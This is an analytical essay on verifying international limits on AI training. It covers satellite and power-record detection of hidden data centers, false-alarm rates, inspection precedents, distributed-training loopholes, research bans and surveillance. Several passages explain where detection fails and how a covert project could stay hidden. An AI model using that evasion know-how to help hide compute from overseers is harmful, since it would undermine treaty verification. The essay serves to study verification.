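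Governments could reduce the cost by closing only the sites best suited to training and allowing inference elsewhere with resident inspectors and link limits. They would still have to guard the closed sites, because the owners could quickly restart the chips if the agreement broke down. David (in Somerville) thinks that better tools would make a treaty cheaper and therefore more likely. If adding these tools to existing data centers takes about a year, a government that waits for a treaty before funding them can expect to pay for most of a year's shutdown.

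## Finding hidden computing power

Power sensors and resident inspectors can only monitor buildings that have been declared. When a treaty took effect, most AI chips would enter the register because their owners reported them, but the authorities would have to look for the rest, which could be numerous. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. If the authorities couldn't trace chips through sales records, they would have to find the buildings that housed them.

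### What a data center gives away

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat. According to the figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. That is 5,000 watts per square meter, about five times what strong midday sun delivers to a roof. Removing this heat takes heavy cooling equipment, which usually stands around the building or on its roof. Satellites can photograph this equipment, as TechSpot explained in an article on Epoch AI's map of American data centers.

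Infrared cameras can measure the heat a data center gives off. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls them particularly promising for finding concealed sites because heat is difficult to mask. Their usefulness depends heavily on image resolution. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) compares the public satellite Landsat-8, whose thermal pixels are 100 meters wide, with the commercial HotSat-2, whose pixels are 3.5 meters wide. A 2,000-square-meter building would fill a fifth of one Landsat-8 pixel but about 160 HotSat-2 pixels. SatVu, which operates HotSat-2, advertises in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its customers can see when a data center goes live. But those customers already know where to point the camera. Searching a whole country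 at that resolution would be much harder, and clouds block the view.

States look for heat and other signs of hidden computing power with national technical means, which are satellites, signals intelligence and other tools they can use without the other side's consent.

| Sign | Ways to detect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Heat and cooling plant | Satellites, aircraft | Small sites use ordinary air conditioning |
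| Power draw | Utility records, spying on the grid | Many factories and hospitals also run day and night |
| Construction | Repeated satellite images, building permits | Work may finish before anyone looks |
| Purchases | Customs data, bank reports, suppliers' records | Most buyers are innocent; domestic chips cross no border |
| Staff | Whistleblowers, informants | Small sites employ few people |
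| Network traffic | Signals intelligence | The distinctive traffic stays inside the building |
| Noise and vibration | Sensors near the site | Useful only once there is a suspect |

Electricity use gives a rough measure of computation. At 1 kilowatt per H100, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700 megawatt-hours, which is what 65 American homes use in a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes what 6,500 homes use. Wasil and colleagues compare this method to economists' use of energy consumption to check China's reported growth. A utility can also see that a data center, unlike most commercial buildings, uses nearly the same power at night as by day, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. The United States has 137 known mining sites with an estimated 10,275 megawatts between them, according to figures Koopmanschap and Barten cite, and the largest draw up to 500 megawatts. A flat load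 of 10 megawatts is therefore a reason to investigate a site, but it doesn't show that the site holds AI chips.

Purchase records can narrow the search. A large data center needs transformers, chillers and backup generators as well as chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' documents to find undeclared sites. Customs officers could look for a region that imports far more hardware than its declared facilities need. Wasil and colleagues see a precedent in the US State Department's Blue Lantern program, which checks foreign buyers of American arms before and after shipment.

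A data center is often easier to detect while it is being built than once it is running. Teague and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, a seabed data center with 100,000 H100s that would draw about 150 megawatts. Thermal satellites would be unlikely to detect it in operation unless the water was shallow or calm. But its builders would need submarine power cables and large pressure-resistant hulls. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes skills similar to those needed for the hulls, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the cables. Analysts can watch the shipyards and track the ships. Teague and colleagues conclude that a rich state could build such a site if it cared more about secrecy than cost, but that hidden sites on land are more likely.

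Repairs would be the hardest problem underwater, and on land they are also a clue to a hidden site. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have nearly 50 interruptions a day, and a site with 100 chips would have one every three weeks. Not every fault needs a technician, but a large hidden site still needs permanent staff, any of whom might reveal it, while a small one can manage with occasional visits.

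### Which states can look

The United States, China and Russia have large fleets of reconnaissance satellites, and France, Germany, Italy, Israel, India, Japan and South Korea have smaller ones. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share signals intelligence with the United States under the Five Eyes arrangement. Most other countries depend on an ally or buy commercial satellite images, and a supplier can stop selling. In March 2025, the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to a government service that provides commercial satellite images.

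An international inspectorate would also depend on others for satellite images. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has no satellites, but it routinely uses such images to check what states report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections.

Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands are small, but they can demand records from the companies that make the chips, the memory and the lithography machines, and these records are more useful than pictures. The United States has an advantage in financial intelligence because so many payments for international trade pass through American banks. A coalition that pooled this information would see more than any single member could.

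Whether the territory's government cooperates matters even more. A government looking for a company's secret data center on its own soil can order utilities to hand over meter readings, fly drones over an industrial estate and send police to a warehouse. If the state itself runs the secret project, a foreign government looking for it has to rely on satellites, spies and whatever its allies will share, so the same 10-megawatt building is much harder to find. The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally. This suggests they cannot yet do it well, though an agency that could would have good reason to keep that secret.

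### From 100,000 chips to 100

The table goes from the largest site to the smallest and follows Koopmanschap and Barten, except that the power figure for the largest site comes from Teague and colleagues. Each site could finish the training run in the fourth column in just under ten months. The sizes of these runs happen to match the main thresholds in law and in the proposed treaties.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Building and cooling | Training run (FLOP) | Rules with this threshold |
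|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | Very large building or campus, industrial cooling | 10^27 | Bans proposed by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2,000 square meters, cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 10^26 | California SB 53 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Small commercial building, air-cooled chillers | 10^25 | EU AI Act; ban proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues |
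| 100 | 0.1 MW | 12-meter container, ordinary air-conditioning units | 10^24 | Ban in the MIRI draft |

A site with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a small city, so noticing it takes no special technique. A site with 10,000 chips fits in a modest building, but its cooling plant is unusual for a building that size. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A row of tall cooling towers beside a building of 2,000 square meters is therefore a strong clue that it houses a data center.

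The clue disappears at 1,000 chips, because air-cooled chillers can handle 1 megawatt. These are long metal boxes on a roof or a concrete pad, like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 chips, a few outdoor condensers are enough, and air conditioners of that type serve 43% of American commercial buildings. A drone could take a sharper picture than a satellite, but that wouldn't help, because the equipment would still look like an ordinary air conditioner.

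The researcher Joshua Clymer ran the best public test of satellite detection, using a program he built to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller sites, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. They base their breaking point of 10,000 H100-equivalents largely on this result, which fits what they say about cooling equipment.

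Four sites are too few to prove that small sites are invisible, because a program that normally found half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The perfect score on large sites is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten give no sample size. If there were 20 large sites, a program that normally missed 14% of them would still find all 20 about 5% of the time. Clymer would have needed about 60 large sites without a miss to be 95% confident that the program misses fewer than 5% of large sites.

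Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The question is important and the test would be cheap to repeat, so someone should run it on several hundred sites between 0.5 and 20 megawatts, in several countries, and report how often the program mistakes other buildings for data centers.

A bigger reason for caution is that the breaking point applies to sites nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites, aircraft and power records to work only partly against deliberate concealment of 100,000 chips, and to fail at 10,000. They stress that this is very uncertain, and still think 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal. So a government can be fairly confident of finding a careless company with 10,000 chips, but not a competent state with as many.

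### The false-alarm problem

Even a test that finds every hidden site is of little use if it also flags thousands of innocent ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A test that flagged 5% of innocent sites would produce 17 to 66 false alarms among the larger data centers, but 500 to 1,500 among all those above 0.1 megawatts.

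If there are k hidden sites among N innocent ones, and the test detects a hidden site with probability s and wrongly flags an innocent one with probability α, then the share of alarms that are real is

s × k / (s × k + α × N).

If there were one hidden site and the test had a 90% chance of detecting it, between 1% and 5% of the alarms in the larger size class would be real. In the class that starts at 0.1 megawatts, the share would be between 0.06% and 0.2%. An alarm there would be almost worthless as evidence, even though the test correctly clears 95% of innocent sites.

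A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining pictures with power records, since a site that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of electricity. If the second test had the same error rates, counting only the sites that both tests flag would reduce 66 false alarms to about three and 1,500 to 75, but it would also lower the chance of catching the hidden site from 90% to 81%. In practice the mistakes will overlap. A cold-storage warehouse, for example, has large chillers and runs them all night, so both tests may well flag it.

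Declarations would remove most known data centers from the list. This nearly solves the problem at 10 megawatts, because a building that has all the signs of a data center but appears on no register is suspicious. It helps much less at 0.1 megawatts, where most buildings that resemble a small AI site are not data centers. The United States has millions of mid-sized commercial electricity customers. If a million of them resembled a small AI site, a 5% error rate would produce 50,000 false alarms. A register of AI chips would not help rule these out, because their owners have no AI chips to declare.

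### Inspecting suspected sites

Once the tests have produced a list of suspicious buildings, inspectors have to go inside. They can tell a cold store from a room full of AI servers in minutes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images and public reports as most useful when inspectors can follow them up. It also suggests borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking a facility's design, to make sure a declared data center has no hidden rooms.

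The workload seems manageable for large sites. If one team can visit 50 buildings a year, two teams could clear 66 false alarms in that time and 30 could clear 1,500. Clearing 50,000 would take 1,000 teams. Governments could probably afford even that, since they employ far more people to inspect restaurants. The bigger problem is that nearly all the visits would be to innocent businesses, and under a treaty some of the inspectors would work for a rival state.

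The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar argument in early 1963, while negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but Soviet officials worried that the inspectors would spy. No scientist had calculated either number, and Daley describes both as political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept. The two sides never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required on-site inspections.

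An AI agreement with a fixed quota of inspections would have the same problem. If one guilty site is hidden among 66 innocent ones and inspectors choose at random, seven visits find it about 10% of the time and three visits about 4%. Among 1,500 innocent sites, seven visits find it 0.5% of the time. The real odds would be better, because inspectors would visit the most suspicious places first. But a quota that worked for 10-megawatt sites would have to be many times larger for small ones, and governments once failed to agree on whether to allow three inspections or seven. They might well do as they did in 1963 and ban only what they can detect from outside, which here would mean only some training runs.

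Better technology may not settle the dispute over access. Daley argues that AI analysis helps inspectors detect violations but also lets them infer more secrets from the same visit, which gives the host more reason to refuse inspections. Domestic opponents of a treaty can use any remaining doubt to demand more access.

The START treaties, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, are a more encouraging precedent. Under the last of them, New START, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. Inspectors visited sites on an agreed list and checked them against data the two governments had exchanged. Each side monitored the rest of the other's territory with its own satellites, and both promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Wasil and colleagues suggest similar promises for AI.

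This arrangement worked because missile silos, bombers and submarines are large enough for satellites to watch. START is therefore a good model for counting chips in declared data centers, and for an agreement about sites of 10,000 chips or more, but it is little guide to whether inspectors could find 100 chips in a container. The rights it granted were also temporary. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) notes that the START system held for a few decades. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026.

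The closest precedent for visits to undeclared sites is the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997, which lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member state. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years, although members accused one another of violations. A government that demands an inspection may reveal its intelligence sources, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. Governments would probably be even more reluctant to demand inspections of small AI sites, because false alarms would be so common. The MIRI draft partly avoids this problem by also allowing random inspections, which don't imply an accusation.

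### Training spread over many sites

All these estimates assume that a training run happens in one place. Distributed training, which spreads a run over many sites, weakens any rule based on the size of a single cluster.

The published record is still far from the frontier. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using machines on several continents. A common estimate of training compute is

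FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

which gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026, has 72 billion parameters, and volunteers' machines trained it over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That makes about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what Grok 4 took. Someone may have completed a larger run since.

Between these two models, the compute rose eightfold in about 16 months, or nearly fivefold a year. Compute for frontier training has been growing at the same pace, so these two data points don't suggest that distributed training is catching up. This is reassuring if the threshold is high, but not under the MIRI draft, because Covenant-72B used about half of the 10^24 FLOP at which the draft's ban begins. The model's developers worked openly with willing participants, and doing the same work in secret would be harder.

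MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges a loophole in the draft, which already prohibited unregistered networks of small clusters but would be ineffective against them if nobody could detect violations. To measure the problem, a MIRI staff member reviewed published experiments and built a simulator that predicts how well distributed training would work at scales nobody has tried.

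As a result, MIRI added a limit on memory. Owners would now have to register any cluster that is faster than 16 H100s or has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The memory limit matters for newer chips, which often have more memory for the same speed. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes instead of 80, so the largest unregistered cluster of H200s falls from 16 chips to nine. In the simulator, the change nearly doubled the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and required five times as many separate sites. These results are extrapolated a long way from small experiments, and MIRI published them in a summary of a forthcoming report.

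More sites mean more chances of discovery, and MIRI relies on three further measures to increase those chances. First, governments would locate most existing chips when the agreement began and monitor them, leaving few to divert. Second, inspectors who found one suspicious site could look for evidence that led to others. Third, whistleblowers would get rewards and protection. A frontier-scale network would have tens of thousands of sites, according to MIRI, and technicians would have to visit each one. If each technician had a 1% chance of reporting the project, 100 technicians would give a 63% chance that at least one did, and 500 would give more than 99%. These figures assume that technicians decide independently, which they may not do in a state-run project where the staff are loyal or afraid.

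MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such a network secret. That seems right for a frontier model, but the argument is weaker at lower thresholds, because a training run just above 10^24 FLOP would need far fewer sites and people. Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments may have to monitor even fairly small data centers, but at those sizes satellite detection fails and false alarms multiply.

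### The odds of a covert project

Plan A is the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China. In a comment printed with *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the team estimates a chance of around 10% that China would win by cheating, meaning that a covert project would reach "TED-AI" before 2040 without detection. TED-AI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The team thinks the agreement is much more likely to fail openly, with a chance of about 50% that it collapses or seriously weakens by 2040.

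The estimate assumes that the covert project has prepared well and begun diverting chips before the agreement starts, but still has only about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. It also assumes that the project cannot easily use the best legal AI systems for its research, because the authorities monitor inference, and that the search for existing chips goes well. Astral Codex Ten reports that the team expects governments to locate 98.5% of these chips, mainly because most are in huge data centers and sales records lead to the rest. The team calculates that a hidden project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. According to the website Timewell, the team kept revising the scenario until late September 2026, so these numbers are provisional.

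The most doubtful step is the claim that the delay would last more than ten years. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling tenfold a year, better methods would make up for a 30-fold shortage of chips in 18 months. The covert project could then do what the leading companies could do before the deal, though that would still fall short of TED-AI. A delay of more than ten years requires the project's methods to improve much more slowly than the industry's do now. That is plausible for a small, isolated group with little compute for experiments, but only if few new methods leak from the legal laboratories. One skeptic asked about a sudden breakthrough, such as a design modeled on the human brain. The team answered that people have long tried this without success and that such discontinuities are rare.

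A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog raised a different objection to the scenario's conclusion that cheating would not be worthwhile, given a less than 10% chance of victory. The reader argued that China might gain simply from slowing America down, and could then run a covert project as a bonus. If so, low odds of winning would not deter cheating, and deterrence would depend on the penalty for being caught, about which the estimate provides little information.

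Plan A can also tolerate far more hidden compute than a ban on training could. Of the 20.2 million AI chips that Epoch AI has counted, 1.5% is about 300,000. If they were as fast as H100s, they could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in ten days. Plan A can accept this because it is meant to keep the covert project behind legal developers, who continue to advance. Under a treaty that prohibits everyone from training above 10^24 FLOP, there would be no such lead, and a hidden cluster of that size could exceed the limit in a few hours.

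Astral Codex Ten accepts that even Plan A would work only for a limited time. The essay argues that agreements between governments that distrust each other become impossible once university-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. It expects this problem to become pressing within a few decades. With training costs falling tenfold a year, that would happen much sooner.

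## Watching people: researchers, buyers and whole populations

The measures described so far mostly involve monitoring machines. A state has to monitor people when better training methods threaten to reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous training run, when hidden sites become too small to stand out, or when ordinary computers can do the training. Limits on research affect perhaps ten thousand specialists. Searching for small hidden sites involves checking the records of millions of customers, and searching phones and home computers for forbidden programs would affect nearly everyone.

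### Why the limits reach research

The MIRI draft would restrict research into better general training methods, distributed training, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Some of this work could continue under supervision, and the rest would be illegal to carry out, fund, teach or publish. Work on applications such as drug discovery or climate modeling would stay legal. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it necessary here because better methods would eventually let people train a dangerous model on consumer computers.

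A research ban that most people obeyed could give a coalition much more time. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that criminal penalties would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If methods then improved at a tenth of their former pace, the 500-fold fall that would bring a 10^26-FLOP run within reach of 16 H100s would take 27 years instead of 2.7. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* assumes, after correspondence with Scher and colleagues, that methods would still improve by 50% a year under the draft, in which case the same fall would take 15 years. Both figures are guesses, but even 15 years is far more than the few months a coalition would gain by halving its chip limit.

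The work needed to check on researchers depends on who counts as one. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, of whom a few hundred may be critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, the chip industry employs around a million, and millions or tens of millions know the technical basics. If one interviewer can see 200 people a year, annual interviews would take 25 interviewers for the company staff, 350 for everyone at the conferences, and 50,000 for ten million people. Checking on the leading specialists is therefore quite feasible, but it would miss a few outsiders trying a different approach to AI on ordinary hardware.

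Governments can also pay researchers to do other work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects so that they would not sell their skills. The MIRI draft would let inspectors monitor where former AI researchers work, and providing those researchers with other jobs would make a ban easier to obey.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

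Scher lists 28 measures for enforcing limits on research. He sorts them by target and ranks them within each group by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks.

| Target | Measures | Ranked first | Ranked last | People most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations | Researchers, officials and those close to them |
| Declared high-risk organizations | 12 | AI review of code | Controlled workplaces | Staff of AI and chip companies |
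| Use of declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training runs for new methods | Allowing only approved models | Chip owners and users of AI services |
| Non-proliferation | 3 | Preventing AI that can do AI research | Securing algorithms and data | AI developers |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects. Intelligence agencies could follow known experts, look for unusual hiring or chip rentals, and read what people publish. Researchers tend to write down their ideas and results, so a search of their offices and computers might produce good evidence.

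He prefers automated checks for organizations that have declared themselves. An AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only suspected violations, which would keep most trade secrets from human inspectors. The inspectors would still need proof that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

Scher also thinks highly of reviewing the training runs on declared chips. A covert team might develop a better method on a small hidden cluster, then want a large cluster to make full use of it. If inspectors saw the code for every run on the large clusters, an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. The team could avoid this check only by training on hidden chips, which would limit the size of its runs.

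Other measures mainly help honest companies. Five or more employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that no forbidden research was under way, much as American executives certify their companies' accounts. This would cost little, but a company that was competent at cheating would arrange for the signatures. Registering research plans in advance would prevent accidental violations and make it harder for a company to call a deliberate violation an accident.

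For researchers, the most intrusive measures are probably monitoring software on their work devices, secured workplaces that ban personal phones, sting operations and lie detectors, though Scher does not rank the measures by intrusiveness. He places stings and lie detectors at the bottom of their group, and for lie detectors he has good reason. The CIA requires them for its staff, but scientists have not established that they work for screening. If 10 of 10,000 researchers were breaking the rules, a test that caught 80% of the guilty and wrongly flagged 10% of the innocent would flag eight violators and 999 innocent people.

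Monitoring inference for forbidden research would reach more people than any other measure. Software would scan all prompts, outputs and tool use on declared chips, including the conversations of ordinary chatbot users. Many AI companies already scan conversations for prohibited uses, so adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. It would be much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the scanning covered everything.

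Searches raise a similar problem of trust. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve warrants. The MIRI draft would require a state to admit inspectors within 24 hours of an approved challenge, up to 20 times a year. But approval requires a consensus of the Executive Council, which includes the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory.

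### When AI systems do the research

Interviews, lie detectors, signed statements and workplace monitoring all get their information from human researchers. These methods make sense while progress requires rare human skills as well as compute. Once AI systems can do the research, a covert project needs only compute and a capable model. Its leaders could dismiss most of the people who might otherwise confess, defect or make a careless remark.

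Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. These systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than people, especially if they run on consumer hardware. The one advantage he sees is that few people object to closely monitoring a machine. An inspector could demand a full record of an AI system's work, whereas a similar demand on a human researcher would raise serious legal and moral objections.

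That advantage applies only on declared chips. Sixteen H100s, few enough to escape registration, have enough memory for the largest open models. In a hidden room, they could run AI systems as researchers and test some of their ideas, with no employee monitoring to evade. They would provide too little compute for the large experiments needed to tell whether many promising methods work at scale.

Governments could instead try to stop anyone from building AI systems that can do AI research. One option Scher describes is to limit code to 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score low on tests of AI research skills. A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks these skills, because nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Governments would also have to keep existing models with these skills out of the wrong hands, and Scher doubts that company security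 would withstand an attack by a well-funded state.

If research becomes fully automated, limits on research will depend on the same chip registers and searches for hidden sites as limits on training. They will also have to cover smaller clusters.

### Rewards and protection for informants

An insider can report what a project is doing, which satellites can't show. The usual model for rewarding such reports is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program for reports of financial crime. Since 2010 it has paid more than $2 billion to informants, who receive between 10% and 30% of the money the agency collects. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would apply this approach to violations of AI chip export controls. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* recommends a parallel program for unauthorized training.

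The MIRI draft would also protect employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who report violations, along with relatives who might suffer for the disclosure. Nondisclosure agreements would not bind them, reports could be anonymous, and retaliation would itself violate the treaty. Member states would help informants and their families travel safely and offer them asylum, which may matter more than money to someone in a secret state project.

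A reward that depends on a fine works against a rich company, but a state running a secret project may never pay a fine, and a small group may have no money left to pay one. A coalition would probably need its own fund to pay fixed amounts for confirmed information.

Smaller projects are also less likely to be reported. Large distributed runs need many installers and technicians, such as the 100 or 500 technicians in the earlier calculation. But *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates that 32 H100s in two places could exceed the MIRI draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP within about two years. Five people could run that project. If each had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 5%, and it would be lower still if they were loyal volunteers.

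Whistleblowing is one of the best measures because it needs no new technology and barely affects anyone outside the project. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* rates its effectiveness as high against private groups and low against states, whose insiders are hard for a foreign program to reach.

### Buyers, tenants and subscribers

When nobody who knows about a project talks, investigators can look for it in the records of the companies that serve it. These records vary a lot in how much they show about training and how many people's information they expose.

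| Record | What it could show | What it would miss | People exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments and invoices | Purchases of servers, cooling equipment and leases | Small orders; a state's own purchases | Firms that buy computing equipment |
| Electricity accounts | A steady load day and night | What the electricity is for | Businesses, and eventually households |
| Cloud logs | Who used how many chips and for how long | Privately owned chips | Cloud customers |
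| Internet providers' records | The volume, timing and destination of traffic | The content of encrypted traffic | Every subscriber |

Financial records are the most useful, because hidden training is expensive. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates what the hardware would cost if a developer divided it among unregistered sites joined by ordinary internet connections: about $441 million to repeat the training of Llama 3.1-405B, a large open model from 2024, and $3.8 billion for a 10^26-FLOP run. A private company would find purchases of that size very hard to hide. It could split them up, but banks already look for customers who divide payments to avoid reporting rules.

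The same method fails for small training runs. The hardware for 10^24 FLOP costs only $1.6 million, which a hospital might spend on a scanner. To find that spending, investigators would have to examine ordinary equipment purchases by a great many firms. The bank's records would show only that a firm had bought servers, so someone would still have to visit.

Electricity records have the same limitation. Sixteen H100s draw about 16 kilowatts, as much as 13 average American homes. That would stand out on a household's bill but not on a restaurant's. Police have used electricity records to look for indoor cannabis farms, and a search for small AI sites would also turn up many of those farms. Investigators would get better results by combining meter readings with purchase records, but they would then be building a detailed file on each business.

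Cloud companies hold better evidence about the work itself, since they log which chips each customer used and for how long. These logs can support the customer checks described under chip tracking without revealing anyone's data. Reading what customers type is much more intrusive, and neither approach covers chips that a project owns.

Monitoring by internet providers would expose the most people to surveillance and yield the least information. Distributed training methods now compress the updates sites exchange so heavily that a run of more than 10^25 FLOP needs less than 40 megabits per second at each site. The average American connection downloads at 310 megabits per second and uploads at 57. Most traffic is encrypted, so an investigator would see only its volume, timing and route. The operator could vary the timing and send the data through intermediaries with little effect on the training.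 *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* rates this kind of monitoring as very ineffective against both private groups and states.

Limiting connection speeds would hinder distributed training more than monitoring would. In the paper's simulations, cutting each site's connection from 100 to 10 megabits per second raised the hardware cost of a 10^25-FLOP run from $31 million to $2.8 billion, and the number of sites from 34 to 3,082. But the sites could be among ordinary homes and offices, so the limit would have to apply to everyone's broadband. The paper calls this burden extreme and rejects the idea.

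### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that, if distributed training keeps scaling up, large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. A government would then face a problem that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in general terms in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

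His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if nearly everyone behaved well, a few people would use one to destroy cities. Banning the research would fail because others would rediscover the method, and the materials would already be everywhere. Threats of punishment do not deter the "apocalyptic residual", his term for the small group who would destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves.

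The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines this condition by three features. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal. The world has no reliable way to solve the most serious problems of cooperation between states. People and governments have a wide range of motives, including some very destructive ones. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

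His general remedy for a technology that lets individuals cause mass destruction is preventive policing, based on surveillance close enough to catch people while they prepare. His example is a "freedom tag", a name he chose for its Orwellian sound. Everyone would wear this device around the neck, and software would interpret the recordings from its cameras and microphones in real time. Suspicious activity would be referred to an officer, who could question the wearer or send a drone or the police.

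Bostrom calculates that, if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, the system could cover the world for less than 1% of global output. He does not estimate what it would actually cost. At $140 per person, covering today's population of about eight billion would cost $1.1 trillion a year.

He also warns that such a system could help despots suppress rebellion, impose the majority's views on everyone else, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. Building it in advance and leaving it switched off would still risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". But a government that waited for a clear danger might be too late, because the system would take years to build. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each use, and starting with narrower steps such as tracking dangerous materials and screening laboratory staff. He does not conclude that universal surveillance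 would be desirable overall, and whether it would be an acceptable way to enforce AI limits is a separate question from whether it would work.

Bostrom's categories fit AI awkwardly. As long as dangerous training requires thousands of AI chips, those chips resemble the uranium or plutonium needed for a real nuclear bomb, and states can control them. In a note, Bostrom groups a race to build superintelligence with dangers from competition between a few powerful actors. For those he recommends stronger global governance, and he doubts that domestic surveillance would help much. It might even worsen conflict between states. AI would resemble his bomb made of glass and batteries only if dangerous training became possible on common hardware.

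### What total surveillance would see of a training run

Bostrom notes that whether preventive policing works depends on how long the dangerous act takes, how visible it is, and whether the police can distinguish it from legal behavior. Training a large AI model takes weeks or months, which gives the police time to act, but it is hard to see and hard to distinguish from legal behavior.

Cameras could record the delivery of servers and the faces of the people who install them. After that there may be little to film, because one person can start a run by typing a command, or by asking an AI agent to do it, and the chips then work unattended. A street camera would show only someone entering a building, while the freedom tag would show the command on the screen. Bostrom observes that the tag would make encryption useless, since the authorities could see what people read and type.

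Location data might reveal who looks after the sites. At the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 run, about one fault per 50,000 chip-hours, a 16-chip site would have a fault about every four months, and the 34-site run would have one about every four days. A technician's phone might therefore appear repeatedly at the same 34 addresses, but the phones of other repair workers, such as those who service photocopiers, would show a similar pattern. Once the police had found one site, the same data would be far more useful for tracing the others.

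Bulk interception, the large-scale collection of communications, could catch people careless enough to discuss a project in messages the state could read. It would also show which computers exchanged data, but the exchange would look much like a backup or a video call, for the same reasons that monitoring by internet providers fails.

Even very intrusive surveillance is better at following a suspect than at finding one. It would work best during preparations, when people recruit colleagues, buy equipment and talk about their plans. A person working alone who already owned the hardware would have few preparations to make.

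### Cheaper watching, unequal states

The cost of hiring people to watch and listen used to limit surveillance. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees for some 16 million people, not counting informants. At the same ratio, watching the whole world would take about 45 million employees.

AI removes much of that work. Someone who speaks 15,000 words a day produces about 7 million tokens a year. In 2025 Google charged ten cents per million tokens of text read by its small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so processing a year of one person's transcribed speech would cost about 75 cents. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, there would be 800,000 false alarms a day worldwide, which 16,000 officers could review if each handled 50 a day. Processing video would cost more, and so would the equipment to collect and transmit everything.

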